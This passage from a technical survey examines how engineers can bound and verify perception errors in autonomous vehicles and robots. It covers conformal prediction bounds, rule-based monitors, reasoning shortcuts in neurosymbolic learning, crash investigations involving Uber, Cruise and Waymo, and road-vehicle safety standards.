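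The proof assumes that the fitted curve never underestimates how much the detection rate varies within a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their tests, but they have no theoretical argument for it. The confidence intervals also assume that the 181,000 data points are independent, although each run contributed about 362 of them and successive images look much alike.

### Bounds that hold for whole runs

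Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, treat each run as one example, which avoids the problem of successive images being similar. They divide the system's states into regions and record the largest perception error in each region during each run. Conformal prediction turns these maxima into an error bound for each region, and the regions' permitted failure rates add up to the overall rate α.

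Reachability analysis then computes every state the system could reach if its perception errors stay within the bounds. The system remains within these states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. Images within a run may depend on one another, but the runs must be independent and come from the same controller in the same conditions. The calculation also requires correct equations for how the system moves.

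Geng and colleagues extended the method and tested it with α = 5 per cent on two simulated systems. One was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, although it was trained on unblurred ones. This mismatch does not weaken the guarantee, because the calibration runs also used blurred images, and only a change after calibration would weaken it.

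Half of the 4,000 recorded runs, each 90 steps long, were kept for testing. With error bounds that varied with position across seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best bounds that varied with time. The error bounds held in 95.2 per cent of the test runs. Verification took 256 hours with the seven regions, compared with 48 hours with the time-varying bounds.

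The other system was a one-tenth-scale racing car that took a corner using 21 laser distance readings. With nine regions, the analysis proved that a car whose errors stay within the bounds remains at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, compared with 19.99 for the best time-based bounds. The error bounds held in 97.5 per cent of the test runs.

The equations for the racing car assume that its tyres do not slip, so on a dusty floor the reachable sets could be wrong even if perception were perfect. The guarantee also permits the car to come closer to the wall in one corner out of twenty. Reducing this rate to one in a thousand, with the allowed failures split evenly over nine regions, would take at least 8,999 calibration runs. Geng and colleagues used 1,000.

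### Compared with a conditional certificate

A conditional certificate for the warehouse vehicle has the form "if the axioms and the perceived facts are true, the vehicle should stop for o". The interval methods instead give a statement of the form "if the model of movement is right and the measured error rates still apply, the system becomes unsafe with probability at most p, with confidence c". The probability p applies to future runs, and the confidence c accounts for the chance that the test sample was unrepresentative. Conformal prediction gives a single probability that accounts for chance variation in both the calibration sample and the future run.

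Both statements are conditional. One depends on the perceived facts being true, and engineers already know that some will be false. The other depends on the measured error rates applying, which they may, and engineers can collect evidence that they do. Unlike a proof about the controller's beliefs, the probabilistic guarantee also improves as perception improves. For example, TaxiNet's failure probabilities are lower with its guard.

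However, like the error rates it is calculated from, p is an average, here over runs, and it goes out of date when conditions change.

### What a rule base would need

None of these systems reasons with description logic, but the construction does not depend on how the controller reaches its decisions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* allows perception to output something other than a state, which a rule base needs because a perceived ABox may describe an impossible situation. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is then

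P(s, s′) = Σ α(s)(y) · [f(s, g(y)) = s′],

where the sum runs over all perception outputs y, and the bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. For the warehouse, the engineers would have to supply:

- a finite list of true situations s, each a true ABox together with the vehicle's position and speed, with the unsafe ones marked
- the measured probability α(s)(y) of each perceived ABox y in situation s
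- the decision g(y), which the reasoner and the control software produce from y
- a model f of how the vehicle and the people around it move.

Suppose that out of 100 test images of a person on the path, the detector labels 93 as a person and 5 as litter, and misses the person in 2. If the other facts are correct, the entries for this situation are:

| Perceived ABox | Probability | What the reasoner derives | What the vehicle does |
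|---|---|---|---|
| Person(o), on(o,p), Path(p) | 0.93 | StopFor(o) | stops |
| Litter(o), on(o,p), Path(p) | 0.05 | DriveOver(o) | drives |
| Path(p) | 0.02 | no StopFor fact | drives |

The vehicle therefore keeps driving with probability 0.07. Unlike the soundness theorem, a transition model covers the last row, because it includes the vehicle's action whatever the reason for it. This means the engineers also have to specify what the vehicle does when the perceived ABox is inconsistent.

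The main obstacle is the number of situations. If a path has ten places and each may be empty or hold a person or litter, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arrangements, and engineers could not realistically collect representative images of each. They would have to measure error rates for single objects and multiply them, assuming that errors on different objects are independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues make the same simplification by treating TaxiNet's errors in position and heading as independent. Movement is also harder to model than on a taxiway because people walk about. An interval Markov decision process could represent each person's movement as an open choice, with the analysis assuming the most dangerous available step.

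Once the tables exist, the engineers can recalculate the failure probability after a rule change without collecting new images, provided the vehicle stays within the situations they measured. A new axiom changes g but not α, so they only need to run the reasoner again on each perceived ABox and redo the calculation. The conformal bounds, however, depend on runs recorded with a particular controller. A changed rule can send the vehicle along different routes, so the engineers would have to record new runs.

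## Experiments on whether logical agreement indicates correct perception

Some researchers have added a rule to a working detector and counted the errors that break it, to measure what share of perception errors contradict the rules. Others have built the rules into a network so that its output cannot break them, then measured how often the output is true.

### A rule about heads and limbs

In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) describe indirect ways to find a detector's errors in operation, when there is no ground truth to check against. A monitor can compare the detector's output with a second sensor, earlier images, knowledge about the world, or the activity inside the network. The network's confidence is often misleading. When Cheng and colleagues gave a classifier for handwritten digits 10,000 pictures of clothing,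 it classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability above 0.95.

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, tested the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. The rule is meant to expose people the detector missed, especially those partly hidden by other objects. Ordinary detectors do not report limbs, so Schwalbe and colleagues trained small models to mark the pixels that show an eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle. They attached these models to the inner layers of two detectors without changing the detectors.

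The monitor uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. If a pixel shows a body part to degree a and belongs to a detected person to degree b, one version of the rule holds to degree 1 − a + ab. For a pixel with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the rule holds to degree 0.28, and the alarm value is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

As with the warehouse statement Free(p), the monitor can detect a missed person only because it treats the absence of a person box as a statement that nobody is there.

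The test used MS COCO, a public collection of annotated photographs, and the detectors Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1. An image counted as faulty if people the detector missed filled at least half of some 33-by-33-pixel window. The first two rows of the table give the probability that a randomly chosen faulty image or pixel gets a higher alarm value than a sound one, so guessing would score 0.5. The third row gives the best value of a score that weights precision far above recall.

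| Measure | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of images | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Ranking of pixels | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Precision-weighted score | 0.49 | 0.90 |

The monitor was clearly better than guessing but far from reliable. For EfficientDet, engineers could set the alarm threshold to catch at least 98 per cent of faulty images, but up to 40 per cent of the alarms would be false. If they kept false alarms to 5 per cent, the monitor would catch only about one faulty image in ten.

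At the first setting, the monitor adds little compared with raising an alarm on every image. Schwalbe and colleagues report that 27.7 per cent of images are faulty, but this figure appears to describe Mask R-CNN. Their recall-weighted score for EfficientDet is what an alarm on every image would achieve if about 58 per cent of the images were faulty. Such an alarm would catch every faulty image, but 42 per cent of its alarms would be false. At the stricter setting, discarding the images that raise an alarm would lower the share of faulty images from 58 to about 56 per cent.

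The monitor found less in Mask R-CNN, the better detector. Two detectors are too few to establish a trend, but the result is plausible because a good detector has usually already reported the people whose limbs are easy to recognise. The extra models also depend on what the detector's inner layers contain, so the monitor can't flag a person who leaves no trace there. Even in Mask R-CNN, the area that the ankle model marked had an overlap of only 0.21 with the true area.

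The rule held to an average degree of at least 0.97 over all pixels for both detectors, although more than a quarter of the images were faulty. Most pixels show no body part, so they satisfy the rule trivially. A detector can therefore score high on consistency and still miss many people.

Schwalbe and colleagues also tested the reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, to find false detections of people. The rule ranked false boxes well, with values of about 0.93 for Mask R-CNN and 0.98 for EfficientDet. But only 1.6 per cent of Mask R-CNN's boxes and 0.03 per cent of EfficientDet's were false by their definition. With errors this rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. If it caught 90 per cent of EfficientDet's false boxes and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, only about one alarm in 190 would be correct.

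The rule was more useful for finding weaknesses before deployment. In the images that most violated it, Schwalbe and colleagues found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and that Mask R-CNN drew boxes too small around people who appeared cut in two by an object. Engineers can collect more training images of such cases. Some alarms came instead from animals and puppets, which also have parts that look like human limbs.

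### Networks that cannot break the rules

Engineers can make contradictions impossible instead of waiting for one to appear. Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026) do this in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* for ALCI, which extends ALC by letting axioms use relations in reverse. They turn the TBox into a circuit, a graph whose nodes add or multiply the numbers they receive. The circuit takes a description of two objects, listing the classes of each and the relations between them, and outputs 1 if the axioms allow the description and 0 if they do not.

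The construction has three steps:

1. A program rewrites the axioms so that "not" applies only to single class names, and splits nested expressions with the help of new names.
2. It starts with every combination of classes for the first object, relations, and classes for the second object.
3. It removes combinations that cannot occur in any model of the axioms, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.

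For the warehouse, the program would remove every combination in which an object is both a person and litter. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the TBox, so the program represents the whole set as a logical formula instead of listing each combination, and compiles the formula into the circuit.

Lazzari and colleagues connect the circuit to a network in two ways. The semantic loss penalizes the network during training for giving probability to forbidden descriptions, but it guarantees nothing about later predictions. The semantic probabilistic layer makes the circuit part of the network, which sets the circuit's weights. The prediction is then the most probable description that the circuit allows, so every prediction is provably consistent with the axioms.

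A small example shows what this can do to an error. Suppose a network gives a crouching worker a probability of 0.6 for person and 0.7 for litter, and treats the two labels as independent. A program that accepts every label above 0.5 reports both, which contradicts the axiom Person ⊓ Litter ⊑ ⊥ and raises an alarm. With the axiom enforced, three descriptions remain:

- litter only: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
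- person only: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- neither: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

The prediction is "litter only", which satisfies the axiom but is wrong. Enforcing the axiom removed the contradiction that would have exposed the error. The semantic probabilistic layer can represent dependence between labels, so its numbers would differ, but it also never produces a contradiction that could reveal an error.

Lazzari and colleagues tested the approach on artificial data. They generated an ontology with ten mutually disjoint classes and five relations, and four datasets that differ in how their points scatter. Each network had to identify the classes of two objects and the relations between them. In the table, the first number is the percentage of test cases in which the network's whole description was right, and the second is the percentage in which it was consistent.

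| Dataset | Plain network | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Circuit layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.4 / 29.1 | 3.0 / 100 | 13.2 / 99.3 | 21.9 / 100 |
| B | 30.6 / 30.7 | 5.1 / 99.8 | 30.6 / 98.5 | 50.0 / 100 |
| C | 6.1 / 0.7 | 2.1 / 100 | 6.3 / 100 | 25.6 / 100 |
| D | 16.4 / 13.3 | 2.1 / 99.8 | 14.8 / 99.8 | 29.1 / 100 |

The circuit layer improved accuracy on all four datasets, so correct rules can help a network, but between 50 and 78 per cent of its provably consistent descriptions contained an error. On dataset C, the semantic loss raised consistency from 0.7 to 100 per cent but barely changed accuracy. DeepProbLog's outputs were almost always wrong despite being consistent in nearly every case, although this may reflect the particular program and training more than the language.

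The plain network's consistency figures should be treated with caution. On datasets C and D, its predictions were fully correct more often than they were consistent. That should be impossible, because the data come from the ontology and any fully correct prediction should therefore be consistent with it. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison between the circuit layer's accuracy and its guaranteed consistency.

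On a graphics processor, the circuit compiled from the ontology also checked large collections of facts almost a thousand times faster than the reasoners HermiT and Pellet, which handle more expressive logics. Lazzari and colleagues say the main limitation is that compilation becomes more demanding as the ontology grows. They leave tests on real data to future work.

### Right decisions from wrong concepts

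Lazzari and colleagues trained their networks on complete descriptions. Annotating every object is expensive, so many neurosymbolic systems, which combine networks with explicit rules, learn only from final answers, as one version of DeepEL did. The network must then learn what the intermediate symbols mean without labels for them.

A network can misread its inputs and still satisfy the rules. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* gives the example of a network that sees three images of digits and learns only that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by labeling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

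Such a solution is called a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain it with a car that must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training images carry only the labels "stop" and "go". Suppose the network learns to report a red light whenever either is present, and never reports a pedestrian. For 1,000 invented images, the outcome could be:

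| In the image | Images | Network reports | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 650 | neither | goes |
| Red light only | 200 | red light | stops |
| Pedestrian only | 100 | red light | stops |
| Both | 50 | red light | stops |

All 1,000 decisions are right and every report obeys the rule. The red-light label is right in 90 per cent of the images and the pedestrian label in 85 per cent, but the network finds none of the 150 pedestrians.

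Engineers then put the network into an ambulance, with a new rule that lets the ambulance cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. Both the old rule and the new one are correct, but the network reports only red lights, so the ambulance drives on in all 150 situations with pedestrians.

Marconato and colleagues point out that a shortcut does no harm if people only want correct decisions under the rules used in training. Wanting only that is reasonable for a car whose rules and surroundings never change. But a shortcut can make it dangerous to revise the rules without retraining the network. It also makes explanations wrong, since the stated reason for stopping for a pedestrian would be a red light.

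Marconato and colleagues cite many benchmark studies in which ordinary training produced shortcuts, but they consider it difficult to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications.

### When shortcuts can arise

A shortcut can occur only if the rules allow the right answer to follow from wrong concepts and the network is flexible enough to learn to predict those concepts. Marconato and colleagues show that shortcuts can persist even with correct and complete rules, error-free labels and infinitely many training examples.

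To state this exactly, let g be the true description of an image, such as "pedestrian, no red light". Let α(g) be the description that the network reports, and β the function by which the rules turn a description into an answer. In the simplest case, where α always gives the same report for the same description, it is a shortcut if it changes at least one description and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

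Such functions can be counted, for example with two bits and the rule "exclusive or", which gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) both give 0, so the network can report either pair when it sees one of them, which allows 2² = 4 assignments. The same holds for (0,1) and (1,0). Of the 4 × 4 = 16 combined assignments, one is correct and 15 are shortcuts.

In general, M descriptions with the same answer contribute a factor of Mᴹ. Suppose the car also looks for a green light and may go only if it sees one and no pedestrian or red light. Seven of the eight possible descriptions then require the car to stop. With no restriction on the network, this rule allows 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.

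Restricting the network reduces the number of shortcuts. If a single network reads each bit separately, only one shortcut remains for "exclusive or". The network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still get every answer right.

Shortcuts also depend on the training examples. If a network that reads digits one at a time is trained only on the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. If it is trained on all pairs of digits, no shortcut remains, because 0 + 0 = 0 determines how the network must read 0, 1 + 1 = 2 then determines how it must read 1, and so on.

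Even then, accurate answers give only a loose guarantee that the concepts are accurate. Marconato and colleagues report that, for a network of this type and a rule that joins k objects, the error rate for concepts is at most proportional to the k-th root of the error rate for answers. For pairs of digits, a 1 per cent error rate in the sums therefore guarantees only that the digit error rate is at most 10 per cent times a constant.

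### Checking the rules before training

Engineers can sometimes check before training whether their rules fix the meanings of the symbols. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat this as a puzzle in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. A network sorts images into four groups, n₀, n₁, n₂ and n₃, and each group must get a different digit from 0 to 3. The intended digits are 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The only rules are that n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3.

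The digits 0 and 3 must be paired, as must 1 and 2. Either pair can belong to n₀ and n₃, and each pair can appear in either order, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments satisfy the rules, and seven of these are shortcuts.

If an annotator adds the fact that n₁ is 1, then n₂ must be 2, and n₀ and n₃ must be 0 and 3 in either order, which leaves two assignments. Takemura and colleagues count four, which is correct only if different groups may share a digit. Adding a second fact, that n₀ is 0, leaves only the intended assignment.

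A quick test for a shortcut is to swap two labels. If the rules still hold, there is one. In the warehouse, Person and Dog could both be protected classes that are disjoint from litter. Swapping the two names then changes no command, so a network trained only on commands cannot learn which name belongs to which class.

Passing this test is not enough, because exchanges of more than two digits can also preserve the rules. Suppose the correct digits for three groups are 0, 1 and 2, and the rule is that each group's digit must follow the previous group's in the repeating order 0, 1, 2, 0. The assignments (0,1,2), (1,2,0) and (2,0,1) all satisfy this rule, and swapping two digits never turns one into another, but the last two are shortcuts.

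Takemura and colleagues therefore use a solver that searches for every assignment the rules allow. When it finds an unintended one, a repair program adds a constraint to exclude it, so removing k shortcuts takes at most k rounds. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so large rule sets may be impractical to check or repair.

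A positive result means that only the intended meanings satisfy all the rules perfectly. It gives no information about the errors of a network that satisfies them most of the time. Even if the rules determine the meaning of Person, the detector may still label a worker in a grey jacket as litter.

### The price of better concepts

The most direct remedy for shortcuts is to label the concepts themselves. For the car, people would mark pedestrians and red lights in the training images, work that learning from decisions was supposed to avoid. Pretrained models that connect images with language can supply these labels with less human effort, but *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* warns that a network trained on them may inherit the pretrained models' mistakes about what a concept means.

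Engineers can also add rules or tasks that separate the concepts. If the ambulance rule had been part of training, a network that classified pedestrians as red lights would sometimes have given wrong answers. This approach requires a true rule that treats the concepts differently, and training images of emergencies in which the difference matters.

Reading each object separately with the same network requires no annotation, but the input must first be divided into objects. This is easy for two digits side by side but hard for a street scene. Takemura and colleagues reduce the annotation work by choosing which labels to ask for. In favourable cases, the number of labels grows only logarithmically with the number of possible assignments, but in the worst case an annotator has to label every ambiguous group.

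Another approach is to allow for a possible shortcut by making the network uncertain about the concepts it may affect. If the network cannot learn from training to distinguish pedestrians from red lights, it should give some probability to each. The car could then take the cautious action for both, though it would make some unnecessary stops. Marconato and colleagues conclude that finding effective methods that don't require significant annotation remains an open problem.

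### Proofs that use a learned concept

Shortcuts also affect attempts to verify a driving network directly. Engineers may want to prove that the network stops for every pedestrian, but no formula over pixels defines a pedestrian. They can put a second, already trained network into the specification and have a solver check the following for every possible image x:

if the detector reports a pedestrian in x, the driving network outputs "stop" for x.

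If the detector has learned the shortcut above and never reports a pedestrian, the condition is never true, so the property holds for every driving network, including one that never stops. If the detector has learned the opposite shortcut and reports red lights as pedestrians, the property is too strict. An ambulance that correctly crosses a red light in an emergency would fail the check.

Engineers can check that the condition is not empty by using the solver to find an image in which the detector reports a pedestrian. But that image might show a red light or meaningless noise, so finding it does not establish what the detector responds to. To learn that, they have to test the detector on annotated images of pedestrians. If the detector misses 2 per cent of them and the proof succeeds, the driving network fails to stop for at most 2 per cent of pedestrians under the test conditions.

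## Accident investigations and the division of safety claims in standards

After a serious crash, investigators can often reconstruct from recorded data what a vehicle's software perceived, which rules applied and what the vehicle did. The published accounts below mention no description logic reasoner, but they describe fixed rules that turned perceived facts into actions, so we can ask of each failure whether a fact was false, a rule was missing or a rule was wrong.

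### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The vehicle detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

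Four rules determined where the software expected an object to go:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of travelling along that lane.
- An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still.
- When an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal. The software might still predict a crossing from the person's speed, but only if it had continually labelled them as a pedestrian.

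The recorded data show the effect of these rules:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the neighbouring lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
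| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the vehicle's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | along the vehicle's own lane |

Each time the software gave the woman a new label, it discarded the evidence that she was moving. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her movement again, the goal it attached to that label was travel along the road, not across it.

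The delay mattered because the software limited its own braking to 7 m/s². The recorded speeds imply that the vehicle was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact, and stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 8.4 m/s². At 2.5 seconds before impact it was about 48 metres away, and a little over 4 m/s² would have been enough.

Two more rules then applied. When a situation required braking beyond the limits, the software suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. If a crash was still unavoidable within the limits after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gradually. The vehicle hit her at 39 miles per hour. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres, so the pause was a response to unreliable perception.

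The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors, and found that the system's design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. But Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training included practice with them.

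Uber later changed the rules so that pedestrians could have the goal of crossing anywhere, objects kept their history when their labels changed, and braking began without a pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That software also labelled the woman correctly from about 88 metres away, so the simulation does not show how much the new rules would have helped with the old labels.

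### A frontal collision recorded as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car ran over her, stopped, then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and filed a redacted version of Exponent's analysis with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

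Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either. An attentive driver would, however, have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The car drove on for these reasons:

1. Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors could see only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software had no accurate record of her position.
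2. The collision detection system relied on that record and classified the collision as a side impact, although the front of the car had hit her.
3. A side impact called for a milder response. Instead of making an emergency stop, the car was to stop in the outermost lane.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane when it came to a halt. But its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software did not accept the location and the car set off again.

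The car reached 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped for good only after one wheel had turned differently from the others for long enough that the software registered a malfunction. The readings that ended the dragging thus came from wheel-rotation sensors and did not depend on the lidar's view of the woman.

One rule made a perception error harmless. The software classified the woman only intermittently in the last second before impact, but the collision rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so Exponent ruled out the unstable label as a cause of the car's later movement. In the Tempe crash, by contrast, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her label.

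It is debatable whether a false fact or a wrong rule caused the dragging. According to Exponent, the root cause was that the car misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, concerned the car's response. As NHTSA quotes it, the car might pull over when it should have remained stationary. Both descriptions are fair, because the car would have made an emergency stop if it had classified the impact correctly or if a rule had forbidden it to move after hitting a person whose position it did not know.

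Outsiders cannot determine how well the rules covered such cases. Koopman (2024), who examined the crash using the same documents, notes that the technical analysis is redacted, and the redacted passages include much of the explanation of how the software chose its response.

### A school bus in Austin

In a more recent case, a person supplied the false fact. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB, the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

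Qu and Veres recommend seeking a second source when a percept is uncertain, but here the second source was wrong. Better legal reasoning would not have helped either. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes an experimental system that looks up the traffic law when a car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, then uses a language model to infer that the car should stop. That inference still depends on a person or system recognising that the lights are flashing.

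Other Waymo incidents are harder to attribute to either perception or the rules. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus on 22 September 2025 and then proceeded before the stop arm had retracted. The recall covers software releases from 20 August 2025 until a new release on 5 November. The fault began with a particular release, but that release could have changed either perception or the rules.

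In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the new software had worked. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA noted that most of the incidents had occurred after the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency is still looking for their causes.

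### Which failures a check of the rules could have found

| Failure | Kind | Could a check of the rules have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: pedestrian labelled as vehicle, bicycle and other | wrong fact | no |
| Uber: no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | missing rule | yes, if someone asked whether the rules ever assign one |
| Uber: a new label erases the object's history | wrong rule | yes, by trying all sequences of labels |
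| Uber: one-second pause before emergency braking | wrong rule | yes, but Uber had chosen it deliberately |
| Cruise: frontal impact classified as side impact | wrong fact | no |
| Cruise: lane edge mislabelled in the map | wrong fact | no |
| Cruise: car may move without knowing where the person is | wrong rule | yes, if someone stated the requirement |
| Waymo: assistant reports no active signals | wrong fact | no |

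A consistency test would probably have found none of these failures, because nothing in the accounts suggests that the rules contradicted one another. The successful checks all require an engineer to state what the vehicle should do and then check whether the rules guarantee it. The engineer could find the missing goal with an emptiness check like the one for conflicting commands. The query returns an empty result if no input ever gives a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

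Dennis and colleagues look for faults like the erased history by running an agent on arbitrary sequences of percepts. An engineer could require that if an object keeps approaching the vehicle's lane, the system eventually predicts that the object will enter it. A model checker would produce a counterexample in which the object's label alternates between "vehicle" and "other" and the system never predicts a crossing. This check doesn't require data on how often labels alternate.

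A proof about the pause before braking could only have confirmed what Uber already knew. Whether the car should brake immediately depends on how many alarms are false and how sudden braking affects people in the vehicles behind, both of which must be measured.

### What accident reports leave out

One death in an accident report is enough to refute a universal claim, such as that a vehicle always brakes for people, but we cannot calculate an error rate from the report because it leaves out the encounters that ended without an accident.

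CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least two dozen violations in Austin. Waymo replied that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the United States. These figures cannot be combined into a violation rate because they cover different places and periods. Twenty-four violations would be a rate of 1.2 per cent if Waymo's cars had met 2,000 stopped buses in Austin over the period, and 0.12 per cent if they had met 20,000.

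Waymo says its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do, and mentions that human drivers in the district had committed more than 10,000 violations a year. That total does not establish a rate either without the number of school buses those drivers encountered.

The Uber investigation does give one large denominator, the roughly 50,000 times the company's test vehicles had driven the route before the crash. But the NTSB does not report how many people crossed in front of the vehicles away from a crosswalk, or how many of those people the software mislabelled. Mislabelling a pedestrian would not have led to an investigation if the pedestrian was already leaving the road or the operator braked.

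This selection also makes accident reports a poor test of safeguards. Suppose a consistency check catches nine of every ten errors that would otherwise cause a crash. Investigators would see only the tenth, and the check would appear to have failed every time.

Investigators can use simulation to test whether another safeguard would have helped. Uber had disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so, like a conditional certificate, it did not establish how often perception would have failed.

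### A reasoning service that reads its facts from text

The same division between proof and measurement appears in commercial software without cameras. Automated Reasoning checks, which Amazon Web Services made generally available in August 2025, test a chatbot's answers against written policies. A language model translates a policy document into logical rules, which the customer can inspect and correct. For each conversation, language models translate the question and answer into logical statements, and a solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules.

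Suppose a company grants parental leave after 12 months of service, not counting unpaid leave. An employee writes that she joined 14 months ago and spent four of those months on unpaid leave. If the language model translates this as 14 months of service, the solver proves that she is entitled to parental leave. The proof is valid, but she has only ten months of service. The number 14 corresponds to Litter(o) in the warehouse example.

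The solver proves that the translated answer follows from the translated rules and facts. Only testing can establish how often the translations match what people wrote. Amazon advertises a verification accuracy of "up to 99%", which is the company's own best-case figure. An overall accuracy figure also does not give the share of approved answers that are wrong.

Amazon also compares several translations of the same text and lets customers choose how much agreement to require. This can expose a mistake in one translation, but the models may all misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, just as two cameras can both misread a grey jacket. When the text leaves a needed fact open, the service can report that the answer is possible but not proven, as under the open-world assumption in description logic.

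*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about language models that call external programs. Such a system can be unreliable even when the program is correct, because the model often does not dependably choose the right program or use its results properly.

### Three standards for road vehicles

Separate international standards for road vehicles cover these problems. ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, such as a brake controller that loses power or a program that departs from its specification. The standard includes formal verification among its methods for software. It sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, the strictest being fewer than one dangerous failure per 10⁸ hours. It sets no such targets for software faults and relies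 instead on how developers design, review and test the program.

A vehicle can be dangerous without any malfunction. The NTSB found that Uber's driving system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the Cruise car's maintenance records that had contributed to the collision. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards. It attributes them to an insufficient specification, such as one that omits people who cross away from a crosswalk, or to insufficient performance by a component, such as when lidar detects only a raised leg.

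ISO 21448 requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger such failures, search for dangerous situations nobody has yet thought of, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developers have to choose and justify the level of risk they accept.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It deals with errors in a learned component's output and covers requirements for training and test data, the safety argument, and monitoring after release.

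For a rule-based system, the claim that "the rules are verified" can involve both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A proof that the reasoner draws exactly the conclusions that follow from the axioms addresses a possible malfunction, which falls under ISO 26262. Whether those axioms are right for a warehouse is a question about the specification, which falls under ISO 21448. Manas and colleagues likewise note that proofs about formalised traffic rules exclude bad outcomes only "under given assumptions".

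### A safety case for the warehouse vehicle

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It starts from one main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each has evidence. The warehouse vehicle does not drive on public roads, so its operator would consult ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks. The same division of claims is useful there too.

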